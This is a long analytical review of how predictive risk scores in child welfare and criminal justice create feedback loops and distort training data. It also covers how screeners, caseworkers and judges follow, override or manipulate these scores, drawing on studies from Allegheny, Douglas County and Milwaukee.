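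Sending a box to officers cut serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30 percent. It also raised calls about gunfire by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase given an average of 0.49. The software used both kinds of incident, so patrols would have lowered a box's later forecasts by reducing property and violent crime and raised them by increasing gunfire calls. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went and did not trace the later forecasts, but the only step missing from a full feedback loop is the software's calculation of new forecasts from these counts.

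### When help makes a dangerous home look safe

The drop in crime that Jabri found creates a different problem. If patrols prevent robberies on a dangerous corner, the corner has few robberies on record, and a model may predict that the corner would be safe without patrols. The same error can occur with families who get help.

Statisticians describe this distortion using two possible outcomes for each family. Let Y be 1 if someone refers the family again and 0 if not. Y(0) is the value Y would take if the agency did not intervene, and Y(1) is the value if it did. Only one of the two happens. To know which families need help, a screener needs E[Y(0)|X], the chance that a family with recorded facts X would be referred again without intervention. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y|X], the chance of another referral under whatever mix of decisions staff used to make.

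If π(X) is the share of such families that the agency helped, and the helped and unhelped families were otherwise alike, then

E[Y|X] = π(X) · E[Y(1)|X] + (1 − π(X)) · E[Y(0)|X]

Subtracting this from E[Y(0)|X] gives the error:

E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y|X] = π(X) · (E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y(1)|X])

The model underestimates risk by the share of families who got help multiplied by how much the help lowered their risk. The error is largest where the agency was most active and most effective.

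Suppose staff have flagged some families as high risk and helped 80 percent of them.

| | Flagged families | Unflagged families |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referred if left alone | 50% | 30% |
| Re-referred if helped | 20% | not applicable |
| Share that staff helped | 80% | 0% |
| Re-referral rate on record | 26% | 30% |

The re-referral rate for flagged families is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 percent. A model trained on these records ranks them as lower risk than the unflagged families, although they are much more likely to be re-referred without help. An agency that trusted the model would move its help from the families who benefit to families at lower risk.

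In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues used over 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County to train two models that predicted whether someone would refer the child again within six months. One model used all the calls. The other used only calls that staff had screened out, so that it would estimate the probability of another referral if a call is screened out, given the information about it (E[Y(0)|X]).

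The model trained on all the calls found more high-risk cases among the children whom staff had screened out than among those who had received services or gone into foster care. The researchers also tested how well each model's ranking predicted placement, which neither model had been trained to predict. The AUC was 48 percent for the model trained on all the calls, slightly worse than guessing, and 62 percent for the other model. If the models had screened in about half of the calls, as staff did, the one trained on all the calls would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, and the other would have screened out 27 percent.

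The usual test, on records held back from training, favored the worse model. The held-back records contain the same distortion, so a model that has learned the distortion scores well on them. To avoid this, Coston and colleagues estimated Y(0) for every case as

ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − ŝ₀(X))

Here ŝ₀(X) is the predicted chance of re-referral without an investigation, and T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they did not. For an investigated family, the second term is zero, so the formula uses the prediction unchanged. For a family that staff did not investigate, the formula adds the prediction's error. If staff investigate 80 percent of similar families, it multiplies that error by five, because each uninvestigated family then represents itself and four similar families that were investigated. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the model of staff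 decisions, π(X), or the model of outcomes, ŝ₀(X), is correct.

Fairness tests can give wrong results for the same reason. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where only boys can attend tutoring and everyone who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to have more false positives among boys, because some of the boys it flagged got tutoring and passed.

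The training method and the test assume that the records include everything that affected both the screener's decision and the family's later outcome. Suppose screeners left alone the flagged families whose callers sounded least worried, and only 30 percent of those families were re-referred. The records do not include the caller's tone, so a model trained on these cases would predict 30 percent for all flagged families when the true figure was 50. No test on the same records can rule out this error. Coston and colleagues think their data cover most of what screeners use, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. The placement test is a partial check from outside the method, but it assumes that caseworkers and judges removed the right children.

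Allegheny's tool does not have this exact fault because its developers fitted it only to children whom staff had screened in, so its training data does not mix the outcomes of two different screening decisions. But services during the investigation may have kept some high-risk children out of care, and those children count as safe in the training data.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it, who should be nearly identical. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the next two months. This is direct evidence that an investigation can lower recorded harm, so helping a family could make a score look less accurate when it is checked against hospital records.

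### When the decision is the predicted event

Unlike harm to a child, which can happen whether or not anyone looks, a placement happens only when a judge orders it. A forecast of placement can therefore come true because officials acted on the forecast.

Suppose 200 children are all in the same danger, and a model gives 100 of them a score of 20 and the other 100 a score of 5. Staff investigate every child with a 20 and half of those with a 5. One investigation in five ends with the child placed in care, and no child is placed without an investigation, so 20 high scorers and 10 low scorers enter care. The model's AUC is 60 percent, even though its scores are unrelated to the danger the children are in. If the developers refit the model to these records, it will learn that whatever put a child in the high group predicts placement.

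In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, workers deciding whether to investigate saw each child's score and predicted chance of removal within two years. That chance ranged from less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to 48 percent for a score of 20. The model had learned these figures from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, so they reflected how agencies had treated similar children years earlier. A worker who took the 48 percent as a measure of danger would be more inclined to investigate, which would make removal more likely.

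*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Unless doctors sometimes continue treatment despite a high estimate, the hospital cannot tell from its records whether such patients would have died anyway or died because of the forecast.

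There is some evidence that risk scores affect child welfare decisions. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, showing workers the scores raised placements. A later model trained on those placements may then give similar children higher scores, but this is still a hypothesis. A county could test it by fitting one model to cases in which workers saw the score and another to cases in which they did not, then comparing the scores the two models give the same children.

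### When contact with the agency raises the next score

Besides distorting the outcomes a model learns from, past decisions can change the facts it uses to score a family. Fybish and Susnjak call this a feature feedback loop ("feature" is another word for predictor). The loop can begin on the first day a score is in use, because it doesn't depend on anyone refitting the model.

Suppose two mothers struggle equally to buy food. A neighbor has called the hotline about the first mother three times, and staff screened out every call. A teacher then reports both families. The model counts three earlier referrals for the first mother and none for the second, so it may give the first mother's children higher scores. If the higher score leads to an investigation, her file gets longer, even if the investigator finds nothing wrong.

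This could matter a lot, because these models rely heavily on such predictors. The model in *Better Together?* used several hundred predictors, but its developers reported that most of its predictive power came from past child-welfare involvement by the child and other members of the household. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit, unpublished for six years, of a model that scores millions of children. In that audit, children with a relative who had been through the child-protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction.

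Neither finding proves a loop. Families with a long history may be more dangerous, and the factor of nine reflects every difference between them and other families. The auditors acknowledge that the pattern may partly reflect risk that passes between relatives. To isolate the effect of contact, researchers need to compare families who were equally risky at the start but had different amounts of contact.

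The default rule that Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey studied provides such families. They found that an investigation made a parent more likely to go to jail, probably because investigators came across crimes in the home. A model that uses jail records, as Allegheny's does, could then give the family a higher score at the next referral. Researchers could test this with the same families by recording each family's score at its next referral and checking whether those just above the old threshold now score higher.

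### Other ways to measure the distortion

Researchers can also measure how contact from outside the agency affects its records. *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement* (Holland, Esserman and colleagues, 2024) matched 4,015 Connecticut families in a home-visiting program with 15,870 similar families. It compared changes in reports over time to estimate how many extra reports came from a professional's regular presence in the home. An agency could use such an estimate to correct its records for families who are under closer watch. This work is further behind in criminal justice, where a review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024), found that little research had tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce into risk scores.

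An agency could hide the score from staff in randomly chosen cases to find out what would have happened under a different decision. This would measure how the score affects decisions and records. It would not reveal Y(0) for the most worrying families, because staff would investigate nearly all of them even without the score, and few agencies would randomly choose not to investigate when children seem to be in such danger.

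Differences between staff can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studies foster care in a child-protection system that assigns call screeners and investigators to cases almost at random. If two investigators receive similar cases but one removes far fewer children, some of the children who stay home are ones the other investigator would have removed. Their later records help show what happens to such children without placement. The method gives no information about children whom every investigator would remove. A default at the hotline can cause the same problem. If supervisors never overrode Allegheny's high-risk protocol, the county would have no new cases with scores of 18 or more that it had not investigated.

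## How often do officials follow or override a score, and with what effect?

Supervisors in Allegheny overrode the high-risk default in more than a third of the referrals it covered between 2016 and 2018. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they overrode the right ones. Researchers got a partial answer from a software fault that, for more than a year, showed screeners the wrong scores for some families.

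### A software fault in Allegheny

The tool calculates a score while the screener is still handling the call. In the first version, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with four earlier referrals as if it had none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later said a likely cause was that some queries searched the tables where data is stored after a call, while the information was still in temporary tables. Smaller errors arose when facts changed later, such as when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

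*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores that correct inputs would have produced. Most were the same or close. Where they differed, the researchers could separate the influence of the displayed score on screeners' decisions from that of the family's actual history.

Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was lower than it should have been and about 30 percent of the rest. If they had simply followed the score, the two rates would have been equal. They also investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever score was shown, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

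Investigators, who never see the score, tended to agree with the officials. Within the same range of scores, more than half of the investigations of referrals whose risk had been underestimated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations.

Screeners were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated referrals with inflated scores much like others with the same score. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. The difference may reflect partial resistance, or it may be chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a revised analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), counted only 41 mistaken labels, so the 95 percent interval around 57 percent runs from about 42 to 72 percent.

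The revised analysis also compared mistakenly labeled referrals with unlabeled ones, adjusting for the correct score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The mistaken label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but together they suggest that the label led to some investigations without good reason.

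Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not affect families at random. Families with underestimated scores may have been in more danger than even their correct scores implied, which would make screeners look better at spotting errors than they were. Screeners could also see the correct records. In a county survey, more than 60 percent said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high, mostly because they had already looked or because the score used the same data. Many screeners probably never noticed the fault, because they had read the family's history before running the model and a low score did not change their minds.

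### How much the default changes

For the two years from December 2016, the county reported how often staff investigated the referrals over which they had discretion:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | 61% |
| High score | 47% |
| Medium score | 42% |
| Low score | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

Supervisors overrode the label 39 percent of the time, and staff investigated nearly a third of the families with low scores. The county explains the overrides by saying that many of the labeled children were older and that the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The model gave these children high scores because of their long histories with the agency.

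Other published override rates are lower. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34 percent through 2017. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) gave 21 percent in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, but they counted children instead of referrals and used a dataset that the county later advised them to replace. The county's figure is the best of the three because it covers the longest period and comes from the office that keeps the records.

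The 61 percent investigation rate doesn't show on its own whether the tool changed what staff did, so De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out which earlier referrals would have received the label. Staff had investigated 58 percent of those referrals before the tool arrived, and they investigated 71 percent of labeled referrals afterward. The study's sample differs from the county's, so its 71 percent does not match the county's 61 percent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent, so staff investigated fewer families with low and moderate scores. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, so the tool is the most likely cause.

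Most of the change seems to have come from the label, which set a default that took effort to reverse and shifted screeners' decisions by roughly 13 percentage points. Once Fogliato and colleagues accounted for the label, decisions followed the ordinary scores no more closely than they had before screeners could see them, though there were signs of a closer link near the top of the scale. The county had hoped for a larger effect, and wrote in 2019 that its defaults had increased agreement with the model only minimally. It was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

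Staff can also get around a score without overriding it. In late 2017, during a staff shortage, Allegheny's screeners began sorting calls into piles by how serious they sounded before running the model. Some calls in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the practice, and the county says it was lucky to notice. An override rate would not include these cases, because the calls had no scores when screeners set them aside.

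### The racial gap, with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' real decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They found that the rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while the workers' decisions produced a gap of nine.

The county then sent them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with these results:

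| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the score, because in the new data about 59 percent of these children would be investigated under the hypothetical rule, while workers investigated about 47 percent, and investigating more children can produce a larger gap. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by using the score to select the same number of referrals as the workers did. Under the score alone, 66 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others would have been investigated. The workers investigated 62 and 53 percent. The gap is still larger under the score, at 15 points against nine, but the difference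 between the score and the workers is smaller than in the new data.

A more basic objection is that nobody had proposed a score-only system. The county has said, including in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), that it never intended the tool to replace human decisions. Cheng and colleagues accept this, but note that critics fear a government short of money might one day automate the decisions.

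The objection is right on the question of whether the tool made Allegheny's decisions less equal. The useful comparison for that question is between the first two rows of the table, where the gap hardly changed. Saying that workers "reduced" the disparity is therefore misleading, because the larger gap was calculated and never actually occurred. But the hypothetical rule does help predict the effect of stronger defaults, which the county was considering in 2019. The harder a default is to override, the closer the results should be to those in the bottom row.

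It is less certain why the workers' gap was smaller. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), most of the workers interviewed said they had not been trying to shrink the gap, and that the reduction was a side effect of judging each case as a whole. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out some influence from the score. The field experiment in *Better Together?* found that access to a score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children.

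The new, cleaned data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the score was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. An investigation counted as right if the child entered care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision to screen out counted as right if neither happened. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

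### A county where only morning teams saw the score

In a large county in the western United States, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet in one-hour sessions to decide on up to four referrals. The county introduced a risk score in December 2021, but a technical limitation meant its software could show the score only in morning sessions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this limitation to study the score's influence in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*.

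The study's dataset has about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child in each referral, but its main estimates use only 6,845. After all adjustments, teams that used the score investigated low-risk and medium-risk referrals about nine percentage points less often than teams that did not. The study found no clear change for very low-risk referrals or for those at high or very high risk. It also reports a shift toward a less intrusive kind of assessment for low-risk families, but this disappears in the most fully adjusted estimates.

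The effects were largest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that supervisors may have learned from the model or learned to ignore it. The model may also have become less accurate. These explanations have very different implications, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

The exact numbers are doubtful because morning teams could choose whether to use the score and may have consulted it in unusual cases. A fairer test compares referrals by whether the score was available, whether or not the team used it. On that test, investigations fall by about four points for low-risk referrals and rise by about five for high-risk ones, which conflicts with the study's summary that only low-risk cases changed.

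After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent. The average risk score was 11 for both, so the score may not explain the difference. Data from before the launch could show whether the difference already existed, but the county's older timestamps were too unreliable to sort referrals into morning and afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a design that depends on this check in one part of the study but call it impossible in another.

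Still, a large effect is unlikely, since the county's overall rate of investigation showed no obvious change when it introduced the score. The display had mixed effects, with investigations rising where the color changed from orange to red but falling where the label changed from "very low" to "low" risk. Unlike Allegheny, this county set no default decision for any score.

### What judges do with scores

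A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the reason reoffending didn't clearly fall was that judges were lenient toward young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many judges regard youth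 as a reason for mercy, so they may knowingly override a score even though the sentence then matches the risk less closely.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. Both tendencies widened the racial gap after Kentucky introduced the scores.

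Albright's result and Cheng and colleagues' Allegheny result rest on different comparisons, although Cheng and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of Albright's. Albright compared defendants with similar scores, while Cheng and colleagues compared the total racial gap in workers' decisions with the gap under a score-only rule. Fogliato and colleagues made a comparison like Albright's and found that, at the same score and for the same types of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high if the referral involved a Black child. The tool did not detectably change this difference.

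Allegheny's screeners could be harsher on Black families at a given score and still produce a smaller racial gap in investigations than the score alone would have, because they followed the score so loosely. Black children had higher scores on average, and under a strict cut-off the score would have decided who was investigated. With screeners deciding, the chance of investigation was 31 percent at a low score and only 61 percent with the mandatory label, so the difference in scores had much less effect on who was investigated.

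In a rough parallel to Allegheny's software fault, judges in Maryland sometimes received the wrong sentencing recommendation because of human error. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Bushway and colleagues (2012) found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenses, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's screeners did the reverse, catching scores that were too low and mostly missing those that were too high. In both places, testing only one kind of error would have given a misleading picture of how well officials handled the other.

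*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, is the most direct test of overrides. It found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

### When an override can beat the score

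Suppose a county can investigate 100 of 200 referrals. Its model gives 100 of the referrals a 40 percent chance of serious harm and the other 100 a 15 percent chance. Both forecasts are right on average, and the model makes full use of the facts it has. If staff follow the score and investigate the higher-risk group, they will reach 40 of the 55 children who would come to harm.

Now suppose a supervisor drops n of the high-scoring referrals and investigates n low-scoring ones instead. The number of such children whom the county reaches changes by

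n(q_in − q_out)

where q_in is the share of harmed children among the referrals the supervisor adds, and q_out is the share among those the supervisor drops. If the supervisor knows only what the model knows, the swaps are as good as random within each half. Swapping 30 referrals then changes the total by 30 × (0.15 − 0.40), a loss of 7.5 children. If callers' accounts help the supervisor to drop families whose real risk is 20 percent and add families whose real risk is 35 percent, the county gains 30 × (0.35 − 0.20), or 4.5 children.

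An override can therefore improve the prediction only if the official has information about the case that the model does not use, and that information is good enough to outweigh the difference in scores. Officials may override for other reasons, such as the Virginia judges' mercy toward the young, but those reasons will not make the forecast more accurate.

This might explain why hotline screeners appear to override better than judges. Screeners have heard or read the caller's account. Allegheny's first model did not use the current allegation, though the county added it to the second version at the staff's request. The western county's model leaves it out by design. During the software fault, Allegheny's screeners also had the family's correct history.

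But during the fault they mostly recovered information that a working model would have used anyway. The study shows that experienced people can often catch a faulty score. Its main measure of success was how closely their decisions matched the corrected score, so it does not show that they can improve on a sound one.

Judges also have extra information, since they hear from lawyers and may see the defendant, yet most judges in the bail study made poor overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found suggestive evidence that the successful 10 percent made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. The judges all worked in the same setting with the same algorithm, so comparing them with each other is much cleaner than comparing judges with social workers. The comparison supports the idea that information matters, but also shows that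 having it does not guarantee good overrides.

This explanation fits the western county less well. Its teams discussed the current allegation, which was not an input to the model, yet Haim and Vaithianathan report that the teams' decisions failed to predict which children the county would remove from home within two years. Choosing referrals by score would have predicted removals better. But this comparison favors the model, because it was built to predict removal, while the teams had to judge whether a child was in imminent danger of serious abuse or neglect.

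So the evidence does not establish that screeners override scores better than judges do. Researchers tested whether judges' overrides predicted what defendants did, but mainly tested whether screeners noticed a faulty score. Comparing the two groups would require running the bail study's test on hotline decisions, with hospital injuries as the outcome.

Experience may matter as much as profession. Many of the screeners who resisted Allegheny's wrong scores had learned to read case records before the scores were introduced. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in 2022, found that less-experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Following the scores closely may do no harm while they are sound. But if the software failed again, a staff hired entirely since 2016 might investigate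 fewer of the families whose scores were too low.

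## How do workers reason about a score when they use it?

Override rates measure how often workers depart from a score. To learn why, researchers have interviewed workers, sat beside them as they took calls and recorded their meetings. Some of this research is ethnography, in which a researcher observes a workplace for months or years.

The closest record comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. The county was running a trial of a new risk score and randomly chose which teams could see it. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by their estimated chance of being removed from home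 within two years.

### Teams that had already decided

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral. They read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after this discussion, as the county had instructed.

When the score matched their judgment, caseworkers said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never heard anyone question a score that supported the team's decision. When the score didn't match, caseworkers usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the score. They suspected that the model gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns on file were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In another referral with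 a score of 19, for suspected neglect, a caseworker noted that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

Some of these objections were correct. The model had 460 predictors, but none came from the current report, so the score could not reflect a new injury. Other objections were mistaken. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, probably because they could see those records, but the model did not use them. A team that discounted a high score because of a parent's record would be correcting for something that was not in the score.

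Middle scores frustrated the teams. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middle scores useless. The screen showed the placement rate for every score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have decided what chance of placement justified an investigation and checked whether the child's rate reached that level, but nobody in the transcripts discussed the percentages. The rates differed only moderately in the middle of the scale, so the teams may have lost little by ignoring a 12.

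Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker argued that the evidence about the child's lacerations was too ambiguous to dismiss. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation.

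The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant link. They treat this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm that, since a referral scoring ten points higher could have anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The trial in *Better Together?* is another reason for caution. There, too, the share of children investigated hardly rose with the score, whether or not workers could see it, because the caller's concerns often mattered more than the family's history. Yet giving workers the score did redirect their attention in other ways.

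Nobody in the Douglas County transcripts objected to the score on principle or treated it as a threat to their authority. However, the tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them. Their reaction may also owe as much to the county's procedure as to their attitudes. The teams saw the score after reaching a decision, so they could easily use it as a check that they were free to dismiss. The score might have shaped the discussion if they had seen it first, but the study did not compare the two orders.

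### Guesswork in Allegheny

Allegheny's staff had used their tool for about five years when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and observed most of them at work. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that used the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

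Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool calculated a score. The county publishes detailed documents about the model, but it deliberately told its own staff little because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers experimented instead, betting on what a family would score and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs for no apparent reason. Surprises like this led some workers to think the tool was unreliable.

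The workers' theories about the score were often right, such as their belief that repeated referrals raised it. They also believed that larger families scored higher. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the model gives the number of children a negative weight, although more parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score. But the workers may have been right about what they saw, since a larger family has more chances of a high score.

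Workers combined these theories with facts from the call. If a high score seemed to come from a long list of referrals, they asked whether separated parents had been reporting each other during a custody fight. One screener described a father who had not seen his 15-year-old son since the boy was three, but whose record might still count toward the boy's score. In another case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from a jailed father who had no contact with the child.

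This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that screeners resisted wrong scores during the software fault because they checked the scores against other information. It does not show that such corrections are usually right. A parent in a custody fight may still be telling the truth about abuse, and Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children to see whether the allegations were true.

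### Pressure to agree, and a dispute about the job

Some Allegheny workers admitted to going along with a high score even though they saw no danger to the child. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Workers did not know whether there was an acceptable rate, but they felt they had overridden the default too often in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assigned most high-risk cases for investigation.

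Staff who overrode the score also had more work, because they had to write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this step to make staff reflect, and it also let them report possible errors. Workers found it tedious. Some said that any reply they got only explained why the score was right, and that they had given up sending comments.

Investigators pushed in the other direction, complaining about being sent to homes where nothing seemed wrong. Since investigators never see the score, a supervisor could not easily explain why the county had sent them. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work.

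The override rates up to 2018 show that the monitoring did not prevent disagreement. But when interviewed later, workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. The county could check this against its more recent override rates.

Several workers said the score never changed their recommendation. One of them then changed a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in while a researcher was watching, and explained, "I have to recommend it." The score was high but below the level that triggers the default. The researchers would have missed this with interviews alone.

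The county and its staff also disagreed about what the score was for. In a 2018 interview, a deputy director said that screeners focused on the immediate allegation but should also consider the child's risk a year or two ahead, and that getting them to trust the score would take time. Kawakami and colleagues found that distrust was part of the problem, but that some screeners also thought their job was to decide whether a child was safe now, and that a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for that decision. Others were willing to consider long-term risk, but nobody had told them how to weigh it against the current allegation. A more accurate model would not settle this disagreement, because a screener can believe the forecast and still consider it irrelevant to the decision.

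One screener also noticed that the county was partly predicting its own decisions, and objected that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely.

The score did help some workers. All the supervisors and some of the screeners said they used it when unsure, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. Another found it useful in reports of dirty homes, where personal values might influence the decision. As in Douglas County, workers mostly disregarded middle scores, here about 10 to 14, so the tool was least useful when they were unsure and the score fell in that range.

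The Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA), a university center in New Zealand, helped build the Douglas County tool. Its paper *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents Allegheny as a success and partly credits human-centered design and the agency's leadership. That account is partly compatible with the one from Kawakami and colleagues. Allegheny did add the type of allegation at its workers' request, but the workers these researchers met a few years later felt that nobody was listening.

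### When workers change the inputs

Two studies of Milwaukee's child-welfare system describe caseworkers changing inputs to get a particular result, whereas Allegheny's screeners changed them to learn how the tool worked. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2021) reports eight months of fieldwork at an agency that served about 900 families, with 55 meetings observed and 20 staff interviewed. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), an overview of Saxena's dissertation, identifies the city as Milwaukee. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years in the same system, including 80 meetings and 20 interviews.

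Both studies examine the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool, which caseworkers use after a child has entered foster care. They rate the child on 104 items, using information from the foster parents, and update the ratings every six months. CANS describes a child's current needs and does not forecast maltreatment, so the studies are only indirect evidence about risk scores like Allegheny's. They are better evidence about how people use any number when they care about its consequences.

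The designers of CANS meant it to help people talk about a child's needs. The state also used it to recommend mental health services, choose the type of foster home and set foster parents' pay. Of the 20 people Saxena interviewed, 17 recognized it as the "rate-setting tool".

Foster parents were paid more for children assessed as having greater needs, and good foster homes were scarce. Caseworkers therefore exaggerated some children's needs so that foster parents could afford to keep them, since repeated moves are bad for children. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next. The incentive also worked against good care, because if foster parents took a child to therapy and the child improved, the next assessment lowered their pay.

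Staff also changed some scores to account for needs they expected. One child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. This made the record a better guide to the coming months, while changes made for the sake of pay made it a worse one. Someone who later trained a model on the scores could not tell the two kinds of change apart.

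Saxena and Guha call these adjustments "repair work", because caseworkers had to put in extra effort to make a badly fitting tool work for families. A program director rejected the idea that staff were gaming the algorithm and said they were interpreting policy, as they always had. But because of the adjustments, the agency sent some children to therapy they did not need, and its records no longer reflected children's actual mental health.

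The agency had also built its own tool, 7ei, which staff liked much better. In 7ei meetings, a team discusses a child's past trauma, relationships and support, scores seven topics together, and tracks how the scores change. Saxena and Guha write that it led to better outcomes for families. Their observations and interviews are good evidence that staff took the tool more seriously, but a study with no comparison group can't establish that the tool improved outcomes. The agency had also invested heavily in training and supervision, which may have helped more than the tool.

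### Police officers and judges

Brayne and Christin found more open resistance in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), which combines fieldwork on police and criminal courts. In both settings, people resented predictive software because they feared it would devalue their skills and let managers monitor them. They delayed using it or obscured the data it depended on. Brayne and Christin conclude that the software moved discretion to less visible parts of the organization, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. A similar shift occurred among Milwaukee's caseworkers, although they altered data mainly to help foster families, not to protect their own authority.

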